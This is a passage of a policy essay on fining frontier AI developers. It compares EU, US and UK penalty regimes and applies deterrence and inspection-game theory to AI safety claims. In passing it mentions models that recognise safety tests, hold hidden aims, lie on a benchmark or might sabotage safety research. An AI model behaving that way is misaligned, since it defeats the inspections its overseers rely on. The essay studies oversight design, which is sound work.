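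A Senate bill from Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would set a lower daily maximum of $250,000 per violation (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). It would also create an AI Safety Board within the Department of Commerce to write enforceable standards. The senators introduced the bill on September 24, and by early October the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote.

### A share of turnover

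Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to providers with turnover below €500 million. The Commission has had this power since August 2, 2026.

The maximum fine is the same whether a violation lasts one day or 300, but the European Commission must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. It must also take account of commitments the developer has made, including any under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The Commission imposes the fine without first going to court. The developer can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

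Obstructing an inspection carries the same maximum fine as breaking the Act's safety rules. This matters because a developer that expected a smaller fine for obstruction than for the fault itself would have a reason to keep inspectors out. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a developer can be fined just for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or denying the Commission access to a model.

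### No maximum

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is the American bill closest to an unlimited fine. It would make developers of the largest models give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights for testing. Nobody could release such a model without taking part. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* gives the penalty as "not less than $1 million per day" and mentions no maximum, so the bill appears not to cap the fine.

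Warner has also sponsored the Secure A.I. Development Act, which has the same feature. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) reports that developers who do not comply would face fines of at least $100,000 for each day their model stays available. The bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model by how well it performs dangerous tasks, or could be modified to perform them, rather than by the computing used to train it, so an enforcer might have to test a model just to prove that the bill covers it.

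A minimum penalty also creates the same problem as pass-or-fail inspections, because officials will be tempted to overlook a late document that would cost the developer at least $1 million. A judge would have no guidance on when to impose $2 million a day and when to impose $200 million. The US Constitution forbids excessive fines, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether that protection applies to companies.

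None of these laws and bills is known to combine independent inspection, graded outcomes and an uncapped penalty. Illinois has outside auditors, but it has no grades and its fines are capped. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has an uncapped fine, but government officials would do most of the testing, with independent assessments where feasible. The developer would receive a risk report rather than a grade.

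### How British courts set an unlimited fine

British health and safety law shows how courts can handle a fine without a maximum. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers, and anyone else their business might endanger, as far as is reasonably practicable. Failing to do so is a crime, which inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive investigate and prosecute in many industries.

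Prosecutors must prove that there was a risk to the public, but not that anyone was hurt. The Court of Appeal ruled this in 1993, when it upheld the conviction of London's Science Museum over dangerous bacteria in its cooling towers. Once prosecutors have proved the risk, the employer must show that it did everything reasonably practicable to prevent it.

Magistrates in England and Wales, who hear less serious cases, could usually fine an employer no more than £20,000 for these offences until Parliament removed the limit for offences committed from March 12, 2015. Judges in the Crown Court, which hears more serious cases, could already impose fines of any size.

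Unlimited discretion could have led to very different fines for similar offences, so the Sentencing Council, which writes guidelines for judges, issued a guideline that took effect in February 2016. The court first decides how culpable the company was. "Very high" means a deliberate breach or flagrant disregard for the law. "High" means falling far short of the expected standard, for example by ignoring employees' concerns or failing to change anything after an earlier incident. "Low" means the company made significant efforts that proved inadequate, and "medium" covers cases between "high" and "low".

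The court then puts the harm into one of four categories, based on how bad the injury could have been and how likely it was. It can move the case up if many people were exposed or if the offence actually hurt someone. Turnover determines which table of fines applies. These are the figures for a large organisation, meaning one with turnover of at least £50 million:

| Culpability | Gravest harm category: starting point (range) | Least grave category: starting point (range) |
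|---|---|---|
| Very high | £4 million (£2.6 million to £10 million) | £500,000 (£240,000 to £1.3 million) |
| High | £2.4 million (£1.5 million to £6 million) | £240,000 (£120,000 to £700,000) |
| Medium | £1.3 million (£800,000 to £3.25 million) | £130,000 (£50,000 to £350,000) |
| Low | £300,000 (£180,000 to £700,000) | £10,000 (£3,000 to £60,000) |

The judge adjusts the figure for matters such as previous convictions, checks that it is large enough to have a real economic effect on the company, and reduces it by up to a third for a guilty plea. If the company's turnover greatly exceeds £50 million, the judge may go above the range.

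The fine for a rollercoaster crash at the Alton Towers theme park in June 2015 illustrates the method. A computer had stopped a train of 16 passengers because an empty carriage had stalled on the track ahead. Engineers did not realise the carriage was there and overrode the computer, and the train hit the carriage. Two young women each lost a leg. The park's operator, Merlin Attractions Operations, pleaded guilty. In September 2016 a judge set the fine at £7.5 million, which was above the top of the range for high culpability, then reduced it to £5 million for the plea.

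British fines for the largest companies have stayed modest. In 2005 a Scottish court fined the gas company Transco £15 million, one of the highest fines for a health and safety offence, after an explosion killed a family of four. For a company with turnover of exactly £50 million, the guideline's highest starting point is 8% of turnover. The same share of a $20 billion turnover would be $1.6 billion, but under the guideline the judge decides how far to move toward that figure.

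This guideline is the closest working model for linking an inspector's grade to an unlimited fine, because the judge has to explain the amount step by step. It would be harder to apply to an AI model's hidden aims. The guideline puts a possible death with a low likelihood in the third harm category, where the starting point for a large and highly culpable company is £540,000. A court could raise that amount for a danger to thousands of people, but it would first need to estimate how likely the harm was. Nobody can estimate that with much confidence for hidden aims, so an AI version of the guideline would need a rule for harms whose likelihood is unknown.

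### One month-long violation under each formula

The table assumes that a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover commits one violation lasting 30 days. It also assumes that every law and bill is in force and applies to the violation, and that California, Illinois and New York's current law would count it as a single violation.

| Law or bill | Calculation | Penalty | Share of annual turnover |
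|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | One violation | Up to $1 million | 0.005% |
| Illinois SB 315; New York RAISE Act | One violation | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | 0.005% or 0.015% |
| Schatz-Warner bill | 30 × $250,000 | Up to $7.5 million | 0.04% |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary violation | 30 × $1 million | Up to $30 million | 0.15% |
| RAISE Act 2.0 | 30 × $1 million, or 30 × $3 million for a repeat | Up to $30 million or $90 million | 0.15% or 0.45% |
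| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order | 30 × $10 million | Up to $300 million | 1.5% |
| EU AI Act | 3% × $20 billion | Up to $600 million | 3% |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | 30 × $100,000 | At least $3 million | At least 0.015% |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | 30 × $1 million | At least $30 million | At least 0.15% |
| UK health and safety law | Guideline for large organisations | No maximum; guideline ranges end at £10 million | Under 0.1% at £10 million |

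This developer takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU maximum equals about 11 days of its turnover.

Which penalty is largest depends on how long the violation lasts. A penalty of $1 million a day would take 600 days to reach the EU's maximum, and the $10 million a day for defying an emergency order would take 60. A daily penalty is therefore largest for violations that go unnoticed or uncorrected for a long time, while the EU could in principle impose its full 3% for a brief but serious violation.

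Days of violation are easier to count for a missing report than for a false claim. Suppose a developer publishes an inaccurate safety claim on its website on March 1 and takes it down on March 30. The FRONTIER Act does not specify whether the violation is the single act of publishing or continues for as long as people can read the claim. Under the second reading, the maximum penalty is 30 times as large.

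### What the enforcer has to prove

Failure to follow a safety framework is often the simplest breach to prove. Under SB 53, the attorney general would have to show what the company promised and what it did, which an inspector can usually find in documents and logs. The attorney general would not have to show that anyone lied or meant to break the promise.

However, the developer writes the promise, so it can choose one that is hard to break. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, says that Anthropic did this just before SB 53 took effect. To satisfy the law, the company published a separate and much thinner document that sets out tiers of risk but requires no safeguards when a model reaches them. The more detailed commitments stayed in its voluntary policy, which California cannot enforce. Gallagher writes for a publication linked to the Midas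 Project, a campaign group that tracks AI companies' promises.

A false-statement violation is harder to prove. California's SB 53 forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages that risk, and, for large developers, whether they follow their frameworks. The law does not require proof that the developer knew its statement was false. But it exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest belief with no reasonable basis is not enough. Illinois has a similar exemption.

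The exemption matters most for claims about properties nobody can observe. Suppose a developer says its model is very unlikely to have hidden aims, and a year later the model turns out to have them. The statement may not have been false, since unlikely things sometimes happen. If it was false, the developer can still point to its clean tests and argue that any careful company would have believed them. It would probably owe nothing for the statement, however much harm followed.

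This exemption is fair to an honest developer, and without it companies might stop saying anything useful about uncertain risks. But the penalty then applies only to carelessness and deceit, and the public bears the harm from honest mistakes. An inspector can narrow the exemption even without settling whether a safety claim is true. Once the inspector has told a company in writing that its model recognises the tests, the company will find it much harder to argue that it was reasonable to rely on those tests when repeating the claim.

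The FRONTIER Act's rule on false statements would be harder to enforce. It covers only the report that a developer publishes with each new or substantially modified model, and the developer must have made the inaccurate statement "knowingly". An enforcer would need evidence, such as an internal email, that staff knew the statement was inaccurate. The bill includes the same good-faith exemption, which changes little because a company that knowingly misleads its readers will rarely be acting in good faith. The bill is stricter about the follow-up report that a very large developer sends to the Under Secretary after an IVO's assessment, where a material misrepresentation is enough without proof that the developer knew of it.

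Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission must find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, so carelessness is enough. British prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt only that the company exposed people to a risk. Under an AI law on the British model, prosecutors would have to prove that the developer created a danger, and the developer would then have to show that it had taken every reasonable precaution. Nobody would need to prove that a safety claim was false. Where a model might have hidden aims, the burden of uncertainty would therefore fall on the company instead of the inspector, although a court would still need evidence that the danger was real.

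### The record to December 2026

California's attorney general had announced no penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. Gallagher describes several cases in which companies appear to have departed from their own frameworks, though she does not present them as legal charges. Two of the cases happened after the law took effect.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated its cybersecurity capability "High". Gallagher says this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under the company's framework. OpenAI wrote at the start of the model's safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also act on their own over long periods. It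 also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear.

A court would have to interpret OpenAI's document to decide who was right. If the court found that OpenAI had broken its framework, SB 53's good-faith exemption would not help the company, because the exemption covers statements, not conduct. OpenAI might use the exemption to defend the sentence about activating safeguards.

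Google's case depends on which model Deep Think was running on, which an inspector could check. On February 12, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further evaluations confirming the model was safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model. The server records and a fingerprint of the weights would show which model customers had used.

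The clearest mismatch between a developer's safety framework and its conduct came before SB 53 applied. In August 2025, xAI's framework said the company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. If the framework contained no exception for coding models, even a small penalty would have forced xAI to defend that interpretation before a judge.

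Illinois and New York have no cases because their laws take effect on January 1, 2027. In the EU, the Commission has sent information requests to more than 30 companies and asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, but by early December it had not announced a fine on a model developer under the AI Act. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models they put on the market before August 2025 comply with the Act. The Commission could impose its first fine sooner if a developer gives an incomplete or misleading answer to an information request, and it could do so without testing any model.

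## What an unlimited fine deters and what it does not

There are no announced fines to study, so the case for removing caps rests on economic theory and on evidence from other industries. The theory goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money.

### The deterrence condition

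Suppose a developer gains g by breaking a rule, for example by releasing a model before finishing its tests. The detection probability p is the chance that someone finds the violation and proves it, and F is the fine. On average the violation costs the developer pF, the expected penalty. A developer that cares only about average gains and losses will obey the rule if

pF > g, or equivalently F > g/p.

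If a violation is worth $1 billion to a developer and the chance of being fined is 50%, the fine has to exceed $2 billion to deter it. If the chance is 10%, the fine has to exceed $10 billion, and if it is 1%, $100 billion.

A capped fine deters only violations worth less to the developer than the maximum fine multiplied by the chance of detection. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, the EU maximum is $600 million, so even certain detection would not deter a violation worth $1 billion. With a 10% chance of detection, the EU fine deters only violations worth less than $60 million, slightly more than the developer's daily turnover. At the same chance of detection, California's $1 million maximum for a single violation would deter only those worth less than $100,000.

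Becker also asked which combination of p and F costs society least. A fine moves money from the offender to the public, so it costs society almost nothing, whereas police, judges and juries are expensive. If offenders respond only to the expected penalty, a government can halve p, double F and get the same deterrence for less money. Repeating this leads to a tiny chance of an enormous fine, which a law that caps fines cannot impose.

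Saving money on inspectors is a poor reason to accept a low p for AI. Inspecting ten developers at $10 million each would cost $100 million, a tenth of what one developer gains from the $1 billion violation, and $10 million is more than Brundage and colleagues expect the most thorough audits to cost. Raising p from 1% to 10% would cut the necessary fine from $100 billion to $10 billion.

For some claims, however, nobody knows how to raise p. As p approaches zero, the fine needed for deterrence grows without limit and soon exceeds what any company owns, and when p is zero, no fine is enough.

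Delay weakens a fine too. A developer racing to win a market may discount future money heavily. At a discount rate of 30% a year, a $10 billion fine that it expects to pay in five years, after appeals, deters it about as much as a $2.7 billion fine paid today.

### Inspectors who react to the fine

The deterrence condition treats p as a fixed number, like the chance of rain, but inspectors choose how often to inspect, and their choice depends on how often they expect to find something. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, calls this mistake the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", after the castaway who believed he was alone.

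In a simple version of his game, the developer chooses whether to commit a violation and, at the same time, the inspector chooses whether to inspect. An inspection costs the inspector c and always reveals any violation, and the inspector values catching one at b.

| | Inspector inspects | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Developer violates | Developer gets g − F; inspector gets b − c | Developer gets g; inspector gets 0 |
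| Developer complies | Developer gets 0; inspector gets −c | Both get 0 |

If F is larger than g and b is larger than c, neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the developer always complies, the inspector saves money by not inspecting. The developer then starts to violate, so the inspector starts inspecting again. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, both choose at random.

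The developer must violate with a probability v at which the inspector neither gains nor loses by inspecting, so vb = c and v = c/b. The inspector must inspect with a probability q at which the developer neither gains nor loses by violating, so g = qF and q = g/F.

Suppose an inspection costs $5 million, catching a violation is worth $50 million to the inspector, a violation is worth $100 million to the developer, and the fine is $1 billion. The developer then violates 10% of the time, and the inspector inspects 10% of the time. If lawmakers raise the fine to $10 billion, inspections fall to 1% but violations stay at 10%, because the violation rate depends only on the cost of an inspection and the value of a catch to the inspector.

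Tsebelis applies this result to regulated companies and concludes that lawmakers who want fewer violations should change the inspector's incentives, by making inspections cheaper or rewarding the inspector more for catching violations. *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993) reports that he got the same result from two more complicated models.

Poor tests raise the violation rate. If an inspection catches only a share d of violations, the rate becomes c/(db). With the invented catch rate of 60% used earlier, the developer would violate about 17% of the time. If models that recognise tests cut the catch rate to 12%, it would violate 83% of the time. If the catch rate fell below 10%, an inspection would cost more than it was worth to the inspector, who would stop inspecting, and the developer would always violate, however large the fine.

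The result also depends on who keeps the money. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) models ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the operator keeps the fines. In the model, the share of passengers who dodge the fare equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. If a check costs €1 and the fine is €40, 2.5% of passengers dodge, and doubling the fine halves that share. An AI agency that kept its fines would have a similar reason to keep inspecting, but it would also profit from wrongful fines. An official whose career benefits from large cases is somewhere between the two models.

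In the model, fines exactly cover the cost of inspection, but in 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that they covered only about half. To explain the shortfall, Avenhaus suggests that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check any tickets.

### Announcing the schedule in advance

Inspectors deter far more violations if they can commit in advance to how often they will inspect. Suppose the fine is $1 billion and they commit to an 11% chance of inspection. A developer that would gain $100 million from a violation then faces an average fine of $110 million, so it complies, and violations fall from 10% to zero. Once inspectors find nothing, they will want to inspect less, so they need a rule that holds them to the 11% rate.

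Tsebelis says that moving first changes nothing, because police who patrol more than the equilibrium rate will later patrol less. That is true only if the police are free to change their minds. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, call a binding announcement "leadership" and argue that it applies naturally to inspection. Leadership may also be more realistic, since inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases, as *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter in a book on verification, points out.

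If the inspector can commit to an inspection rate, a larger fine becomes useful again. With a $10 billion fine, inspecting 1.1% of the time would be enough, so the larger fine reduces inspection costs, as in Becker's argument.

The inspection schedule must not let the developer work out when it could break the rules without being caught. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector with a limited number of visits, which the inspected party can count. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the inspected party obeys while visits remain, but nothing deters it after the last one. The yearly audit in Illinois has this weakness, although an auditor can search past logs for violations that leave a trace. A 10% chance of a visit each month would average 1.2 visits a year, and a visit in March would not make one in April less likely.

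A law could make the commitment credible by requiring a public lottery and giving inspectors a budget they can spend on nothing else. Re-checks under the FRONTIER Act are discretionary, so the Act contains no such commitment.

A company can also move first, by breaking a rule openly and irreversibly before the regulator chooses a response. *Commitment versus Flexibility*, by Leshem and Tabbach, analyses offenders who do this and rejects the usual assumption that they never could. A developer that publishes its model weights does something similar, because nobody can recall the copies. The regulator then has to decide whether an expensive case is still worthwhile.

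### Companies that cannot pay

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) surveys decades of economic research on the limits of Becker's argument. One limit is that a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a developer has $20 billion and p is 1%, its expected penalty cannot exceed $200 million, however large a fine the law allows. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell showed that parties unable to pay in full take too little care, engage in too many risky activities and have less reason to buy insurance.

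A developer near failure has even less to lose. If it expects to go bankrupt unless it releases its model before a rival does, a bankrupting fine will hardly deter it.

Lawmakers can respond by requiring insurance, as Weil proposes, or a deposit before training begins. They can also add penalties that don't depend on the company's wealth, such as fining executives personally or suspending the right to run the model. These measures help with moderate losses but not with the largest ones. Bankruptcy would also create a new danger because creditors might want to sell the model weights, so a regulator would need a say in that sale.

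### Small violations, cover-ups and silence

George Stigler pointed out in 1970 that penalties should rise with the seriousness of the offence, so that someone who has committed a small offence still has a reason not to commit a worse one. A developer that already faces a ruinous fine for a late safety test risks nothing more by forging the result. Lawmakers can avoid this problem by keeping fines for small violations small.

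Larger fines also increase the incentive to hide a violation, as Arun Malik showed in 1990. Suppose a developer can spend $50 million on concealment that cuts p, the probability of being fined, from 20% to 10%. With a fine of $200 million, this lowers the expected penalty by only $20 million, so concealment isn't worthwhile. With a fine of $5 billion, it lowers the expected penalty by $500 million, well above the cost of concealment. The larger fine still deters more overall, but less than its size suggests, and it encourages concealment that makes every later inspection harder.

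At an AI company, concealment could mean discussing risks only in person, keeping logs for only a week or sending test results through lawyers. It could also mean training a model to do well on known tests, which would be harder to prove. The law can require companies to keep records and can punish destroying them as severely as the worst violation the records might have revealed. It would also help if missing records counted against the company.

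High fines can discourage confessions too. Suppose the fine is $10 billion and the chance of having to pay it, p, is 10%, so that staying silent costs a developer $1 billion on average. If the law takes a third off the fine for confessing, the developer still pays about $6.7 billion, so it will stay silent. In 1994 Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed setting the fine for self-reported violations slightly below the expected penalty, here perhaps at $950 million. Confessing is then cheaper than staying silent, and deterrence hardly weakens because a developer planning a violation still expects to pay almost as much. The regulator also learns of the problem while there is still time to repair it.

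The right discount for confessing depends on p, the probability of being caught, which the regulator can only estimate. If p were 1% and the full fine were $10 billion, the reduced fine would have to be below $100 million. Voters might see that as a gift to the company, even though the company would otherwise probably pay nothing.

This solution also assumes that the company knows what it has done. Jennifer Arlen pointed out in 1994 that when a company searches for its employees' offences, it creates evidence against itself, so a larger penalty can make it search less. An AI developer that never tests whether its model sabotages safety research has no bad result to report. The law therefore has to require the tests and treat a company leniently when it finds its own fault, as the NRC does for some White findings at nuclear plants.

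### Fines for developers that did nothing wrong

In the earlier invented inspection, one adverse result in four concerned a claim that was true. Wrongful fines are unfair, and they also weaken deterrence, because a company that may pay a fine anyway gains less by obeying. Avenhaus includes false alarms in a model of arms control for this reason. If an inspector wrongly flags a compliant developer with probability α, and every flag leads to a fine, the deterrence condition becomes

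(p − α)F > g.

The table applies this to a violation worth $1 billion, assuming that inspectors examine every claim.

| Chance of catching a violation | Chance of wrongly flagging a compliant developer | Fine needed | What a compliant developer pays on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | $1.8 billion | $91 million |
| 12% | 5% | $14.3 billion | $714 million |
| 5% | 5% | No fine is enough | Depends on the fine |

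In the second row, where the model often detects the test, the fine still deters violations. But a developer that obeyed every rule would expect to lose $714 million per inspection, and might reasonably stop making the model or leave the country. In the last row, inspectors cannot tell violators from compliant developers, so a larger fine raises the expected loss equally for both and gives neither a reason to change.

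The usual way to reduce wrongful fines is to require stronger proof. Suppose a fine requires two adverse inspections whose mistakes are independent. The chance of catching a violation falls from 60% to 36%, while the chance of a wrongful fine falls from 5% to 0.25%. The fine needed for deterrence rises from $1.8 billion to $2.8 billion, but a compliant developer's average loss falls from $91 million to $7 million. Protecting innocent companies without giving up deterrence is a better argument for high maximum fines than saving money on inspectors. This approach works only if there is a second test that doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

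### Reluctant courts and constitutional limits

Becker recognised that judges or juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe. English law in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries prescribed death for many lesser crimes, but courts and officials seldom carried it out. James Andreoni developed the point in 1991, arguing that people who fear punishing the innocent will demand more certainty of guilt as the penalty rises. If raising a fine from $1 billion to $3 billion cut the chance of its being imposed from 20% to 5%, the expected penalty would fall from $200 million to $150 million.

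Reluctance may be weaker when the defendant is a rich company and the penalty is only money. It could still affect an inspector who knows that an adverse finding will destroy a client, or an official who worries about shutting down a model that hospitals use. A law can reduce this reluctance by letting the decision-maker choose a moderate fine, but a minimum of $1 million a day sometimes rules that out.

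American courts also compare a penalty with the gravity of the offence. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court stopped the government from keeping $357,144 that a traveller had failed to declare, because the forfeiture was grossly disproportionate to a reporting offence. Even if the ban on excessive fines does not protect companies, they have a right to due process. The court relied on that right in *BMW v. Gore* (1996) to overturn $2 million in punitive damages over a repainted car whose owner had lost $4,000. In 2003 it said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional.

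These decisions conflict with Becker's reasoning, which sets the fine by how hard the violation is to detect as well as by how serious it is. If a court capped fines at nine times the developer's gain, they would deter only when p was above about 11%. The conflict is only partial, because the US Supreme Court said in *BMW v. Gore* that a higher ratio may be justified where the injury is hard to detect. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also forbids penalties disproportionate to the offence. Fines with no statutory maximum can therefore still have a legal limit, but nobody will know what it is until a court rules.

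### Tying the fine to the grade

Graded outcomes answer several of these objections at once. Suppose a law used the colours from the invented inspection and set these fines for a developer with $20 billion in turnover:

| Grade | Maximum fine | Proof required |
|---|---|---|
| Green | None | None |
| White | $10 million | One inspection with high assurance |
| Yellow | $500 million | The same, with a right to challenge the evidence |
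| Red | No maximum, but a published guideline | Two independent inspections, or a direct demonstration |

A developer that tests a model late now risks a $10 million fine, and would risk a far larger one by forging the result, so it still has a reason not to forge it. Judges can punish a moderate fault without ruining the company. If they impose a fine of billions, an appeal court can see why in the graded record. The stronger proof required for a Red finding protects innocent developers where a mistake would harm them most.

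Graded fines do not deter a company that cannot pay them. They also give a developer a very strong incentive to keep a finding at Yellow rather than Red, and it could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on lawyers and experts to do so. A guideline under which fines rise smoothly from about $500 million would reduce that incentive. Concealment needs its own grade near the top of the scale, or a developer might hide a Red fault and accept a White penalty for missing records.

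### Evidence on certainty and severity

If offenders care only about the expected penalty, a 10% rise in the chance of being punished deters exactly as much as a 10% rise in the fine. Becker reported that judges generally thought the certainty of punishment mattered more than its severity, and that early studies of seven American felonies usually found the same. He inferred that offenders liked risk. A company can also respond more to certainty, even without a taste for risk, because its shareholders cannot lose more than their shares. Daniel Nagin, reviewing research on individual crime in 2013, also found much more consistent evidence for certainty than for severity. That research is mostly about street crime, which is a poor guide to companies with lawyers and boards.

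Workplace safety gives closer evidence. From 1996 to 2006, California's regulator randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26% relative to the comparison group. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the study covered.

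The experiment shows that inspections can work, but not that fear of a fine was the reason. Inspectors may also have pointed out dangers that managers had missed. In congressional testimony, Levine (2012) noted that the study did not measure how the threat of inspection affected other workplaces, the effect that matters most to deterrence theory.

His testimony includes a case where large fines changed behaviour. In the late 1980s, the federal safety regulator fined a few large plants millions of dollars each for poor injury records. Reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled, because the plants started recording injuries properly. The fines worked because missing records are fairly easy to prove. An AI regulator that punished poor incident logs should expect a similar jump in reported incidents and should not mistake it for a decline in safety.

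More inspections do not always help much. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes another experiment in Gujarat, besides their work on auditors. They worked with the state regulator to double the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants, and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator reserved its costliest punishments for extreme polluters, and the random visits found fewer of those than the visits it had targeted itself. The paper estimates that targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

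A higher chance of a visit therefore raises p only if inspectors find something and a consequence follows. The result also complicates the case for random schedules. Inspectors can combine random and targeted visits by guaranteeing every developer a minimum number of random visits and adding more where they suspect trouble. They could do both because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

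Britain provides the closest test of higher fines alone, because courts raised fines while safety duties stayed the same. According to the Health and Safety Executive's annual figures, the average fine roughly doubled to about £126,000 in the first year of the 2016 sentencing guideline. Deaths at work stayed at around 140 a year until the pandemic. Convictions fell from more than 500 a year to about 325 by 2019–20, as Tsebelis's model would predict, although tight budgets may explain the fall.

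No known published evaluation separates the effect of the higher British fines from the effects of other changes. The Sentencing Council's 2019 assessment examined how large the fines had become, not whether workplaces were safer. Deaths are also too rare and too varied in their causes to reveal a small improvement. The figures suggest that doubling the average fine did not make workplaces much safer, but they provide little evidence about the effect of a fine large enough to threaten a company.

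### What this means for each kind of claim

The size of fine that a claim needs depends mainly on how well an inspector can tell a true claim from a false one.

| Claim | Can inspectors tell true from false? | What removing the cap adds |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Usually, with complete logs | Little beyond a cap in the hundreds of millions |
| Safeguards | Often, by attacking them | More for serious, lasting faults |
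| Capability | Yes if a test succeeds, poorly if it fails | Deterrence against hiding known results |
| Internal deployment | Only with access to the company's systems | A reason to allow access |
| Disposition | Hardly at all at present | Almost nothing for the claim itself |

Suppose a developer gains $50 million by skipping a two-week test, and inspectors with its logs have a 50% chance of proving that it did. A fine above $100 million would deter this. That is a hundred times California's maximum for a single violation, but a law could allow a fine that large without making fines unlimited.

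A developer saves money every day it leaves a failed safeguard unrepaired, so a daily fine is a suitable penalty. For example, a developer that saves $2 million a day by not fixing a weak filter will fix it if the fine is $10 million a day and the chance of detection is above 20%. Since an inspector can demonstrate the weakness, the risk of a wrongful fine is low.

A successful demonstration also proves that a model has a dangerous capability, but not that the developer knew about it. Fining developers heavily for honest misjudgements would encourage them to test less. Heavy fines make more sense when a developer found the capability and hid it, which emails and test records can prove.

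For models used only inside the company, p is close to zero unless inspectors can get in. If the fine for an unsafe internal model were uncapped, the fine for refusing access would therefore have to be uncapped too, or the developer would keep inspectors out.

For claims about disposition, p is barely higher than α, so no fine on the claim can separate honest developers from dishonest ones. The developer may not know whether the claim is true either. A regulator can still punish choices that the developer controls and an inspector can prove, such as repeating a claim after a written warning that the supporting tests were unreliable, or rewarding a model for cheating.

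Lawmakers could also fine the developer for the harm itself, whether or not anyone was careless. This would give the developer a reason to worry about hidden aims even if no inspector could find them. But suppose a developer worth $100 billion sees a 0.1% chance that its model will cause $10 trillion in damage. The public's expected loss is $10 billion, but the developer's is only $100 million, because it cannot lose more than it owns. Even with no legal limit on the fine, the developer would have no financial reason to spend more than $100 million on preventing the disaster.
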